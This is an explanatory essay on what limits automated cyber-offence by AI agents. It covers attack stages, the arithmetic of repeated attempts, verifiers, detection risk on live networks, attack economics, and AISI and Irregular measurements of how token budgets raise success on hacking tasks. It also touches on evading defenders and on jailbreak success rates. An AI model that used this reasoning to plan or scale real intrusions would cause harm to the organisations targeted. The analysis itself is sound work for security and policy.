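# What limits automated cyber-offence by AI systems: computing power, access to targets and measurable objectives

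## What offensive security research involves and what automating it requires

Offensive security means attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses. Companies hire penetration testers to do this with permission, while criminals and intelligence services do much the same work without it. For decades, it required skilled people using narrow tools. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now find software flaws, write programs that exploit them, and work through practice networks with little or no human help. It is still unclear what limits this work when no human researchers are involved. The limit could be computing power, access to targets, or the machine's ability to tell success from failure. It is also unclear who can combine all three.

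### The stages of an attack

An attack usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. For example, a web shop might show one customer another customer's orders. Someone then has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a program or input that uses it to achieve a forbidden effect. This can be hard, because many flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing else useful. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. An n-day is one the maker knows about but some users have not yet patched.

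Attackers get into one machine with an exploit, or sometimes just a stolen password. It is rarely the machine they want, so they look around, collect more passwords and permissions, and move from computer to computer (lateral movement). They also need another way back in, in case someone restarts the first computer or changes the password. Only then do they carry out their goal, which may be to copy out a customer database, or to encrypt it and demand a ransom.

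Several standard models describe this sequence. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the seven-stage Cyberattack Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (controlling the captured machines from outside) and actions on objectives. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, divides the same activity into fourteen tactics in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, which lists stealing credentials and evading defences as separate tactics.

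Some stages of an attack cost more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that vulnerability research, exploit development and elaborate deception of employees have been so expensive that mostly well-funded groups have carried out complex attacks. Finding one zero-day can take an expert months. If a machine makes that stage cheap, the whole attack becomes cheaper, but the remaining expensive stages limit the saving. A system that excels at finding flaws but can't find its way around a network still can't steal data from it.

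### Research on a copy, operations on a live system

An attacker can often find a flaw and write an exploit for it entirely on their own computer. They install a copy of the software, break it, restore it and try again, thousands of times if necessary, without the target noticing. A copy that can be restored like this is a resettable environment.

Operations, such as gaining entry, moving around and taking data, differ from research because they happen on someone else's live system. That system keeps logs, locks accounts and may have a defender watching. A mistake cannot be undone, and it can end the attempt and warn the owner. *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws a similar distinction. It treats vulnerability research and exploit development as one pillar of offensive capability and places command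 and control in another.

The security profession makes its own distinction, which partly overlaps with this one. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), based on interviews with twelve professional testers, distinguishes security researchers, who may study one class of attack for years, from practitioners, who work through short assignments for clients. Practitioners rely on known vulnerabilities and careless configurations. One interviewee said that "you don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment". Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage their users and computers.

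Practitioners do some of their work on copies. For a penetration test of custom-written software, clients commonly supply a separate installation that the testers are free to break. Testers work on live systems when they test internal networks or carry out red-teaming, a covert mock attack with a concrete goal, such as reaching one particular server. The testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed are more cautious on live systems. In network tests they go from quiet steps to loud ones, and early on they leave out automated attacks that would attract attention or crash something. In power plants and similar facilities they agree the scenarios with the client beforehand and carry them out by hand. An automated tool that performs very well on a copy may be useless in such settings, mostly for reasons unrelated to its capability.

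Two kinds of artificial target fall between the private copy and the live system. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which finding a hidden string proves that someone solved it. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing multi-step attacks. Both can be reset, which makes them convenient for measuring people and machines, but they also remove some of the difficulty. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) describes hacking exercises as settings where the program contains little besides the vulnerable parts. Anyone attempting a CTF also knows that there is something to find.

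### What the people contribute

Votipka interviewed ten software testers, who examine programs before release, and fifteen hackers, who examine them afterwards. Both groups described much the same routine. They first gather background on the program. Then they work out how it operates and which parts an outsider can influence, try inputs, and watch what happens, repeating these steps until they find a vulnerability. The routine takes a good deal of judgement, so it is harder to automate than this description suggests.

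Someone first has to choose the target. Some of the hackers in Votipka's study use the first phase to decide whether to keep working on a program or move on to another. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* builds on the same process and makes choosing the software a separate, deliberate step.

Nobody can try every possible input to a real program, so researchers work from suspicions, typically about where a programmer went wrong. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) describes hackers as making and confirming hypotheses, from which they build a strategy. Testers told Happe and Cito that file-upload features interest them immediately because they are hard to build safely. One of the hackers Votipka studied rewrites parts of the target program himself to understand how its developer was thinking.

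Testers also have to work out whether a result is real. If a tester sends a request expecting a refusal and the system returns data instead, the tester may be unable to tell whether the data belong to the account in use or to a stranger. An error message is also ambiguous, since it may come from a vulnerability, a filter working correctly, or a bug that no attacker could use. Even a real flaw may be trivial. Votipka's interviewees put effort into explaining to developers why a flaw matters, and they use past cases to do it.

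Deciding when to stop may be the least mechanical part of the work. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) describes a penetration test as an attempt to falsify the hypothesis that a system is secure. One flaw refutes the hypothesis, but no number of failed attempts can confirm it, so testers cannot tell from the search itself when it is finished. Commercial testers work for the time set in their contract. Happe and Cito report two to four days for a vulnerability assessment, which is a broad check of many machines, five to ten for a penetration test and thirty or more for red-teaming. People who work on their own account have to rely on judgement. One of Votipka's hackers spent a whole summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read reports of flaws in similar programs, went back and found a vulnerability after about a month. It is hard to see what rule he could have used that summer to decide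 whether to give up.

### Fuzzing, the older form of automated search

Security researchers automated one part of this loop long before language models. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watching for a crash. To fuzz a photo viewer, for example, a computer might generate a million corrupted photographs and open each one in the viewer. Better fuzzers track which inputs reached a new part of the code and make further variations on those. Fuzzing works without any guess about where the flaw is, but it requires a copy of the program, attempts that take little computing power, and a sign of failure that a machine can detect. All three are available for many programs.

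Someone has to pick the program and set up the fuzzer, and someone has to sort the crashes afterwards. Happe and Cito judge that the whole process takes too long for a web assessment, which lasts only a few days. Only one of their interviewees mentioned fuzzing to find flaws, and that person was moving to other work because it took so much time and so many resources. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* likewise names the human effort of setting up automated tools as one reason large-scale searches remain out of reach.

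Fuzzing also misses flaws that cause no crash, such as one that lets a web shop's customers see other people's orders.

### Agents and degrees of automation

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command through a tool, reading the result and choosing the next command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts agents with systems that only produce text or images for people to review. A model alone only turns text into more text, so an agent also needs a harness (many writers say scaffolding), the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a budget. These components can be ordinary. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an article by the security company Irregular, describes a general-purpose model, scaffolding and standard security tools.

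The word "agent" does not specify how much of the work a person still does. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in the *Cyber Defense Review*, apply it to both partly and fully autonomous systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale on which AI rises from tool to collaborator to agent, with full autonomy at the top, and adds that most systems now sold or studied as agents do not reach full autonomy.

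*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) and *CAI Fluency* (2025) both use six levels of automation, numbered zero to five, adapted from the standard scale for self-driving cars. Three levels are enough for asking what limits automation. At the lowest level, the model explains a piece of code or drafts a script, and a person makes every decision. At the middle level, an agent carries out the steps itself under human supervision. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the supervisors as selecting targets, reviewing findings and approving further actions. At the highest level, a person gives the first instruction and then takes no further part.

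This last degree is easy to confuse with the top level in *Cybersecurity AI*, which requires much more because the system must handle "all cybersecurity tasks in all conditions without human intervention". A fuzzer can run for weeks with no human involvement after the first instruction, but nobody would call it an autonomous hacker, because it does only one thing. A claim that an attack was "autonomous" therefore tells readers little unless they know both how long the system can run without help and how wide a range of work it can do.

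### Compute, access and a way to check

Computing power is used to train a model, which costs a great deal once, and to run it, which costs a little each time. Developers measure running in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a token budget caps how many it may use in one attempt. A bigger budget permits a longer attempt, but the same money could instead pay for several short ones. The important measure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. The theory of automated search is an attempt to state the conditions under which more computing power can substitute for a human researcher.

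Compute has to be spent on something, and what an attacker can examine or reach varies a great deal.

| Target access | Everyday example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A web browser whose code anyone can download | Reading the program as its developers wrote it, and running copies at will |
| Compiled program | An office program on a home computer | Running copies at will, but with the original code out of sight |
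| Device | A home router from a shop | Probing it on a bench, where each spare costs money and a failed test may ruin one |
| Live service | A bank's website | Sending requests and reading replies while the owner can watch |
| Inside of a network | A laptop on a company's office network | Reaching machines that the outer defences hide, with every step on a live system |

To examine a compiled program, a researcher first has to reconstruct what the code does, which is called reverse engineering. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) is devoted entirely to this work, which Votipka calls essential and time-consuming. The testers Happe and Cito interviewed overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box tests, where they know only what they may attack, towards white-box tests, where they see the full system or even its source code. Full source code reviews are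 nonetheless rare because of their cost. To save time, clients also often give testers access that an intruder would not start with. They switch off firewalls and rate limits, or start the testers on a computer inside the network on the assumption that a real attacker would eventually get that far.

The last ingredient is a verifier, an automatic check that replaces the person who judges whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier needs a measurable objective, which is a goal whose achievement it can establish quickly and accurately. A crash or the hidden string of a CTF is easy to check. "Find valuable documents" is much harder to check because what counts as valuable depends on the company, so the testers in Happe and Cito's study mostly look for such files by hand.

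The web shop is also a difficult case. To recognise its flaw, a checker needs the rules for which customer may see which orders, and these are often undocumented. Testers then work them out by probing and from experience, and they told Happe and Cito that this kind of testing takes most of their time. An automatic check with the wrong rules would run as fast as a correct one, but it would miss real flaws and report harmless behaviour as flaws, so someone would have to review the results by hand.

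## The theoretical argument: when computing can replace human researchers

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, an essay that came out of an experiment in which agents wrote working exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter. He thinks people should start assuming that "token throughput over time", rather than the number of hackers a state or group employs, will soon limit its ability to write exploits, break into networks and stay inside them. He does not claim to be certain, but he would rather people prepare for this and turn out to be wrong than be caught unprepared.

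### Heelan's conditions

Heelan calls a task industrialised when the number of tokens an organisation can use on it sets the limit on what it achieves. He gives two conditions. The first is an agent that can search possible solutions without human help, given suitable tools and an environment to work in. The agent must also be able to read a result and choose a sensible next step, because otherwise extra tokens produce more text without exploring more solutions. The second condition is a fast, accurate verifier that involves no human.

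Exploit writing meets both conditions. Anyone can install a copy of the program, and the tools are familiar. Verification is easy because a working exploit makes a program do something it should not be able to do. In some of Heelan's tests, the checker ran a candidate exploit and looked for a network connection that the interpreter cannot normally make.

Heelan adds a third attribute that he thinks may influence how and when a task becomes industrialised: whether the agent can search for a solution offline and use it afterwards. An agent can develop an exploit this way, on a private copy of the software. Gaining entry, moving between machines, keeping access and copying data out all require some searching on the victim's network, where one wrong action can get the agent thrown out and expose the whole operation. Heelan concedes that his experiments provide less information about these tasks.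 His forecast still covers them, but there he relies on an analogy with other kinds of computer work, discussed below.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) had already made much the same distinction, between resettable environments, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, and irreversible ones, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. The paper models an agent with two loops. In the inner loop, the agent issues commands one after another, up to a maximum number of rounds. In the outer loop, it clears its memory and starts again, up to k times, until the verifier reports success. The paper sets k to 1 for irreversible environments.

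They also argue that cyber-offence is unusually well suited to self-improvement. With a strong verifier, attackers can tell when an attempt has worked, and the money at stake can justify very large spending on computing (they put ransomware payments alone at over a billion dollars a year). Attackers can also use the verifier to improve the agent, by training the model on successful attempts or by comparing versions of the harness and keeping the best. An attacker who faces an irreversible target can gather information about it, build a copy and improve the agent there before the one real attempt. How much this practice helps depends on how closely the copy matches the target.

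The boundary between the two kinds of environment is not always clear. Wei and colleagues class the login page that locks accounts as irreversible, but they give malware that guesses passwords for network services as an example of resettable work. Either can be right, depending on whether the service's owner has enabled lockouts.

### What repeated attempts buy

The case for computing rests on a short piece of probability. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

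1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds once in a thousand runs on average and each run costs $20, the expected cost per success is $20,000. But 1,000 runs give only a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, or $60,000.

Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and a few months of an expert's salary can easily exceed $20,000. This agent could therefore be worth running even though anyone who watched it for a day would probably call it useless. A researcher's judgement about where to look raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and computing raises k, the number of attempts. Under these assumptions, a large enough k makes up for a very small p.

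The assumptions are strong, though. Each attempt must have the same non-zero chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. A person or program must be able to recognise a success. The attacker must also be able to try again after a failure, and the gain must be worth the cost of the attempts.

Tasks differ a great deal in p, which matters even when everything else holds. Suppose an agent attacks 100 programs. Its chance of success per attempt is 10% for 40 of them, 0.1% for another 40, and zero for the last 20. With 50 attempts on each program, it will break about 42 of them. With 1,000 attempts on each, at twenty times the cost, it will break about 65. The total cannot exceed 80 on any budget, because more attempts don't help with the last 20.

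Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what such mixtures do in general. On any single task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, just as the formula implies. Averaged over many tasks, progress is often far slower, and the success rate follows a curve of the form

average success rate ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative

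With a = −2 and b = −0.5, for instance, the success rate is 14% with one attempt, 37% with four, 61% with 16 and 78% with 64. Increasing the number of attempts to 256 adds only ten percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this curve appears only if there are enough very hard tasks, with the density of tasks near p = 0 proportional to p^(−b−1). Their data on mathematics problems and attempts to make chatbots break their rules support the mechanism but don't provide values of a and b for hacking. One chatbot broke its rules on every prompt within the budget of attempts. Because there was no tail of very hard prompts, the success rate against it rose faster than the formula predicts.

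Version 3 of Wei and colleagues' paper prints the signs in its formula inconsistently. It gives exp(a·k^(−b)) with a and b both negative, which would make success less likely as attempts increase. They took the curve from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which reports that the curve often fits but that some results depart from it noticeably.

As k grows, exp(a·k^b) approaches 100%, so extending the curve far enough means assuming that every task is solvable. For the 100 programs above, the curve would eventually overstate the total by 20.

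### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

People disagree about how much such tasks matter in practice. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) compares security to the scheme behind some cryptocurrencies, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle by guessing and whichever makes more guesses tends to win. On this view, cleverness gives no advantage, and a defender makes a system safe by using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use.

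The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough guesses will always solve a proof-of-work puzzle. But a program has a limited number of meaningful states, and a model has a limited number of meaningful ways to explore them, so repeated runs eventually cover the same ground again. After that, the model's intelligence limits what it can find. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when someone puts several weaknesses together. He holds that a weaker model could run forever without connecting them. In the formula, p would then be zero, so increasing k would make no difference.

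Sanfilippo's evidence comes from one flaw and his own trials, and no finite number of failures can show that p is exactly zero. If p were one in a billion, the trials would look the same. This hardly matters in practice, since at $20 a run a one-in-a-billion chance costs $20 billion per expected success. *Large Language Monkeys* offers better evidence against him, because it finds that models of the same family produce curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways. If that held everywhere, a weaker model could match a stronger one by making some multiple of the attempts. But those curves are averages across tasks, and an average can rise smoothly even if the model never solves some of the tasks.

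Heelan's position is closer to Sanfilippo's than the phrase about token throughput suggests, because Heelan's first condition already requires a baseline of ability. It is still unclear how many hard targets require more ability than current models have. AI companies could help settle this by doing what Heelan asks, which is to use a very large, stated number of tokens on real targets such as the Linux kernel and publish how many exploits result, even if there are none.

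An attacker has the same problem on a smaller scale, since they can't tell a hopeless task from a difficult one. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 0.1% or zero. After 3,000 failures, the chance that the task is solvable has dropped to about 5%, and the next $20 attempt has roughly a 1 in 21,000 chance of succeeding. This gives the attacker a rule for deciding when to stop, which the hacker in Votipka's study who spent a summer on one program didn't have, though the rule depends on the initial guess.

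Attackers can also vary their attempts. Wei and colleagues note that the value of repeated attempts depends on how varied they are, and that an agent sometimes gets stuck repeating the same command. An agent that rewrites its own instructions after each failure is no longer making independent attempts with a constant p, so the formula no longer applies. If the agent learns something useful from its failures, its chances improve faster than the formula predicts. Switching to a different model may also help, since the new one may succeed where the old one could not.

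### A verifier that is sometimes wrong

All of this arithmetic assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Capture-the-flag tasks have nearly perfect verifiers, but in a case like the web shop, the checker may not have the rules. Wei and colleagues' claim that cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers is therefore too strong for such cases.

When real findings are rare, even a small error rate can make most reports false. Suppose that 1 candidate finding in 1,000 is real, and that the checker accepts every real one and 1% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts the real one and about ten false ones, so about one report in eleven is real. If an expert needs four hours to examine each report, confirming each real flaw takes about 44 hours of expert time. Spending ten times as much on computing produces ten times as many reports and ten times as much work for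 the expert, so the number of skilled people is again the limit.

False reports also make the search less effective. An agent that stops at its first accepted result will usually stop at a false one. If the attacker trains the model on accepted results, most of the training examples will be false.

Sanfilippo's trials suggest that weaker models make this worse. He found that they sometimes flagged the right part of the OpenBSD code, but only because it resembled code that is often faulty, without understanding why it was dangerous. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report a problem, because they hallucinated less but still could not identify the real one. A test that only counted how often a model pointed at the right code would have ranked the weaker models above the stronger ones.

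The best response is to check each finding twice. If a second checker also accepts 1% of false findings, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the number of false reports falls from ten to 0.1 on average, and about ten reports in eleven are real. The natural second check is to run an exploit and see whether it works. Having a second language model read the same code is a weaker check because it may well make the same mistakes as the first.

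### Why security work came before AI research

The same reasoning bears on why AI has advanced further in cyber-offence than in research, although both kinds of work take people years to learn. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

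One answer is that finding flaws is difficult mainly because there is so much to look at. A researcher with a large codebase uses instinct to pick out a few suspicious places, then studies those closely. With unlimited time, the researcher could trace every line instead and find most of the flaws. A model with mediocre instincts can come closer to doing that than any person can, and it loses little by following a bad lead. In AI research, however, testing an idea may mean training a model, which is slow and expensive even on a small scale. If each test cost $100,000 instead of $20, a one-in-a-thousand success rate would mean spending $100 million per success, which would make good judgement about which ideas to try very valuable.

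This account fits the arithmetic well, but the comparison is questionable because it sets one part of security work against the whole of AI research. If AI companies published lists of slow software and paid anyone who made it faster, models would probably take over that work quickly too, because speed is easy to measure. Nobody would conclude that they had taken over AI research. Similarly, a machine that finds and exploits flaws has taken over the part of security work where success is easiest to measure. The people who judged the model unable to replace AI researchers were also probably AI researchers themselves, and they may see the difficulties of their own field more clearly than those of another.

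The objection seems largely right. Its importance depends on how much of the harm from real attacks comes from new exploits rather than from attackers' later work inside the network.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Inside someone else's network, extra actions can reduce the chance of success. If each action carries a 2% risk of detection, and detection ends the attempt, the chance of completing 50 actions undetected is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The risks below are illustrative, but they show how sensitive the outcome is to the risk per action.

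| Risk of detection per action | Survival after 10 actions | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that works by trial and error will do badly here, however many tokens it has. It may also have fewer tokens to use than the defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that an intruder must either run a model on the victim's machines or exchange data with an outside server, and either can alert the defenders. Defenders can install as much computing power in their own network as they can afford.

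Computing still helps, because an agent can use it to think for longer before each action or to rehearse on a copy, and so need fewer or quieter actions. The 2% figure may also be far too high for many victims. Lohn notes that networks usually contain too much activity for anyone to observe it all, and that small organisations cannot afford staff who watch around the clock. Even when an attack is detected, someone must respond in time to stop it. Wei and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which put the average "breakout time", the time criminals take to spread beyond the first machine, at 48 minutes in 2024.

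Heelan compares the intruder's work to that of site reliability engineers, who keep a company's live systems running. In both jobs a single action can be irreversible, as when an engineer deletes the main database. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' work. He proposes watching for one that does, since a general-purpose model that could do the engineer's job could probably do much of the intruder's.

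The signal could mislead in either direction. An engineer's agent has the owner's permission, good documentation and nobody working against it, so it might succeed well before an intruder's agent. But a company will not hand over its live systems to an agent that occasionally wrecks them. Lohn observes that unreliability troubles attackers less than defenders, so criminals might find such an agent useful before any company was willing to buy it.

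### Attacking many targets instead of one

An attacker who doesn't mind which company they rob can regain repeated attempts by targeting many companies. Suppose an agent survives its 50 actions 36% of the time and then reaches its goal one time in twenty. Its chance of success at any one company is about 1.8%. Across 200 similar companies, the chance of at least one success is about 97%, and the expected number of successes is between three and four. The attacker can't reset any one company, but can treat the group almost like a resettable environment. Wei and colleagues allow for this by counting multiple identical copies of a target as resettable.

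The escape doesn't help a spy who needs one ministry's files, or an army that needs one building's door locks open, which is Lohn's example. The attempts are also less independent than assumed in the calculation, because defenders share what they learn. Lohn warns that more attempts would give defenders more chances to discover and trace attacks and disrupt the servers behind them. If one detected intrusion in 50 led to a shutdown of those servers, the campaign would last for about 80 companies on average and produce one or two successes instead of three or four. A criminal might still be content with that.

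### When an attack pays

Whether the criminal is content depends on money. An attack is worth making, in narrow financial terms, when

chance of success × gain > cost

An attack is profitable on average if the gain multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. With a 0.1% chance and a cost of $20, the gain has to exceed $20,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents will make many more attacks profitable. For years skilled labour was scarce, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. If robbing a small firm brings in $2,000, a human specialist who costs $1,000 per firm and succeeds 20% of the time loses $600 per firm on average. An agent that costs $5 per firm and succeeds 1% of the time makes $15 per firm on average, and can attack thousands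 of them.

Zhuo and colleagues assume that agents can probe thousands of targets "at almost no additional cost", and much depends on this assumption. It may hold for short attempts with cheap models. But *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* reports that one attempt by Claude Mythos at a long attack on a simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, costs $12,500. At a 1% success rate, a successful attack would have to earn more than $1.25 million to be profitable, which rules out most small firms as targets. Prices are falling quickly, though, so this threshold will probably fall too.

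The condition also leaves out the cost of being caught. Adding it gives

chance of success × gain > cost + chance of being caught × loss if caught

The attacker may lose servers, a valuable zero-day that defenders now know about, or their freedom. Zhuo and colleagues discuss the related view that attackers will hesitate to rely on expensive and unpredictable agents when stealth and discipline matter. They answer that criminals have adopted imperfect tools before, such as ready-made phishing kits, once the tools made attacks cheap enough. This precedent applies well to fraud, where an attacker loses almost nothing when an email fails, but less well to espionage, where one failure can waste years of preparation.

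### Whether rising running costs favour attackers

Defenders have to pay for tokens too. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that this may favour attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can use it everywhere, but the best AI tools increasingly cost a significant amount each time they run. If thoroughly searching one system costs $20,000, a company with 1,000 systems would have to spend $20 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick ten and spend $200,000.

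Withers cautions that the effect depends on how much future tools gain from longer runs, and that it matters most for well-funded attackers. He adds that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although developers still launch their best models at tens of dollars per million tokens of output. He says he gives the case for attackers more space because of its consequences, not because the evidence for it is stronger.

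However, defenders can share the cost of searching for flaws. If 1,000 companies use the same open-source library, a $20,000 search costs each of them $20, and a fix protects them all. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* makes this argument for open source, but notes that a flaw in a popular library is worth more to attackers, who will therefore spend more to find one. Sharing costs helps less with software that only one company uses.

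A defender who outspends every attacker may still miss a flaw that one of them finds. Lohn imagines a stronger defending agent that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weaker attacking agent that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a huge pool, and each weakness the attacker finds has a 99% chance of already being fixed, the attacker is almost certain to have at least one left. If the stronger agent instead finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has none left. Withers leans towards the first case because he considers the flaws in complex software practically inexhaustible. Sanfilippo's claim that searches saturate points to the second, at least when both sides have the same model. A defender could then find every flaw that model can detect, and whoever got the next model first would have the advantage.

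After finding a flaw, defenders also have to repair it without breaking anything. Lohn cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded flights in 2024 as an example of the risk. According to *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them. The essay suggests that defenders might then use AI to inspect incoming data continuously and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program.

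## Experiments on how far more computing raises success

The amount an agent gains from a larger token budget has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from probability theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured this gain with the security company Irregular. Each used a subset of its private hacking tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one pass through the agent's loop. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, both also gave the agents a way to condense the record of their earlier steps.

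AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Older models gained too, but less. Many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, the size AISI used in a later analysis, that would be about six tasks, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. AISI also warns that it cannot precisely separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

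The attempts were cheap, costing AISI about $10 each on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt.

These prices are hard to reconcile with the $12,500 that *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* gives for one attempt by Claude Mythos with a budget of 100 million tokens. That is $125 per million tokens, while AISI's most expensive attempt cost at most about $1.20 per million if it used the whole budget. Mythos probably costs more than the models in AISI's test, but that doesn't explain a hundredfold gap. An agent rereads its own history at every step, and developers usually charge much less for text a model rereads than for text it writes. The $12,500 figure may come from applying the price of written text to every token. If so, far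 more attackers can afford long attacks than that figure suggests.

### The price of each further gain

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, worth some 5.4 points each. For a budget of B tokens,

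success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4% × log₂(B / 2 million)

Doubling the budget from 2 to 4 million tokens raises the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. Doubling it from 50 to 100 million gives the same gain but takes 50 million extra tokens instead of 2 million. Another 25 points, to reach 55%, would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

Each further gain therefore costs exponentially more, but this may not stop attackers if the starting price is low enough. At $1 per million tokens, the attempt with 1.25 billion tokens costs $1,250, which is little compared with months of an expert's pay. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling tenfold a year, as Withers estimates it has, an attacker can afford more than three extra doublings each year for the same money. The formula gives a negative success rate for very small budgets and a rate above 100% for enormous ones, so the real curve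 must bend at both ends.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar rise on Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, where success increased with both the money spent and the tokens used per attempt. It found no such pattern on BOTS v1, an exercise in which agents investigate attacks as a company's security staff would. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS v1 at a lower cost than some of the other models. If this holds more widely, defenders can't count on matching attackers' gains just by spending as much.

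### The cheapest budget for a success

Cost per success follows a U-shaped curve as the budget grows. With a very small budget, almost every attempt stops before it achieves anything, so each success costs a lot. With a very large one, much of the money goes on attempts that a mistake has already ruined, or on tasks the model can't solve. AISI and Irregular predicted this shape and then found it on subsets of their difficult tasks.

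The formula above shows how it arises. The table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million tokens | 1.3% | $93 |
| 2 million | 5% | $40 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $37 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $57 |
| 50 million | 30% | $167 |

For any logarithmic curve of this kind, the most cost-effective budget is about 2.7 times the budget at which the model begins to succeed, here roughly 1 million tokens. Stopping each attempt as soon as it succeeds would lower the last figure to about $130 but barely change the most cost-effective budget.

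The best token budget for each attempt therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who will rob any company does best by making short attempts on many targets and giving up early on each. A spy who needs one ministry's files may have to make long attempts, because the successes that use few tokens come mostly from easy tasks. If a task takes 30 million tokens, a thousand attempts of 3 million each will all fail.

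Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues, much as Zhuo and colleagues do, that smaller organisations will become worth attacking as successful attacks get cheaper, but it gives no measured costs for attacks on them. If the cost curves from the tests also apply to these attacks, the small companies with the flaws that are easiest to exploit would become worth attacking first.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

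AISI's later work, *More compute, more capability*, helps to explain the logarithmic pattern. It compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 78 CTF tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. Tasks that take a person longer also need more tokens. Because the tasks range from minutes to many hours, each time the token budget is multiplied, models can solve another group of longer tasks.

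The exact relationship between task length and token use is less clear. AISI gives a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one billions. These claims are hard to reconcile. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task would need 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so 5 million would become 200 million, not billions. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no model solved, which may be the ones where extra tokens help least.

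Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI, which uses an 80% success rate, estimates that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also appears faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

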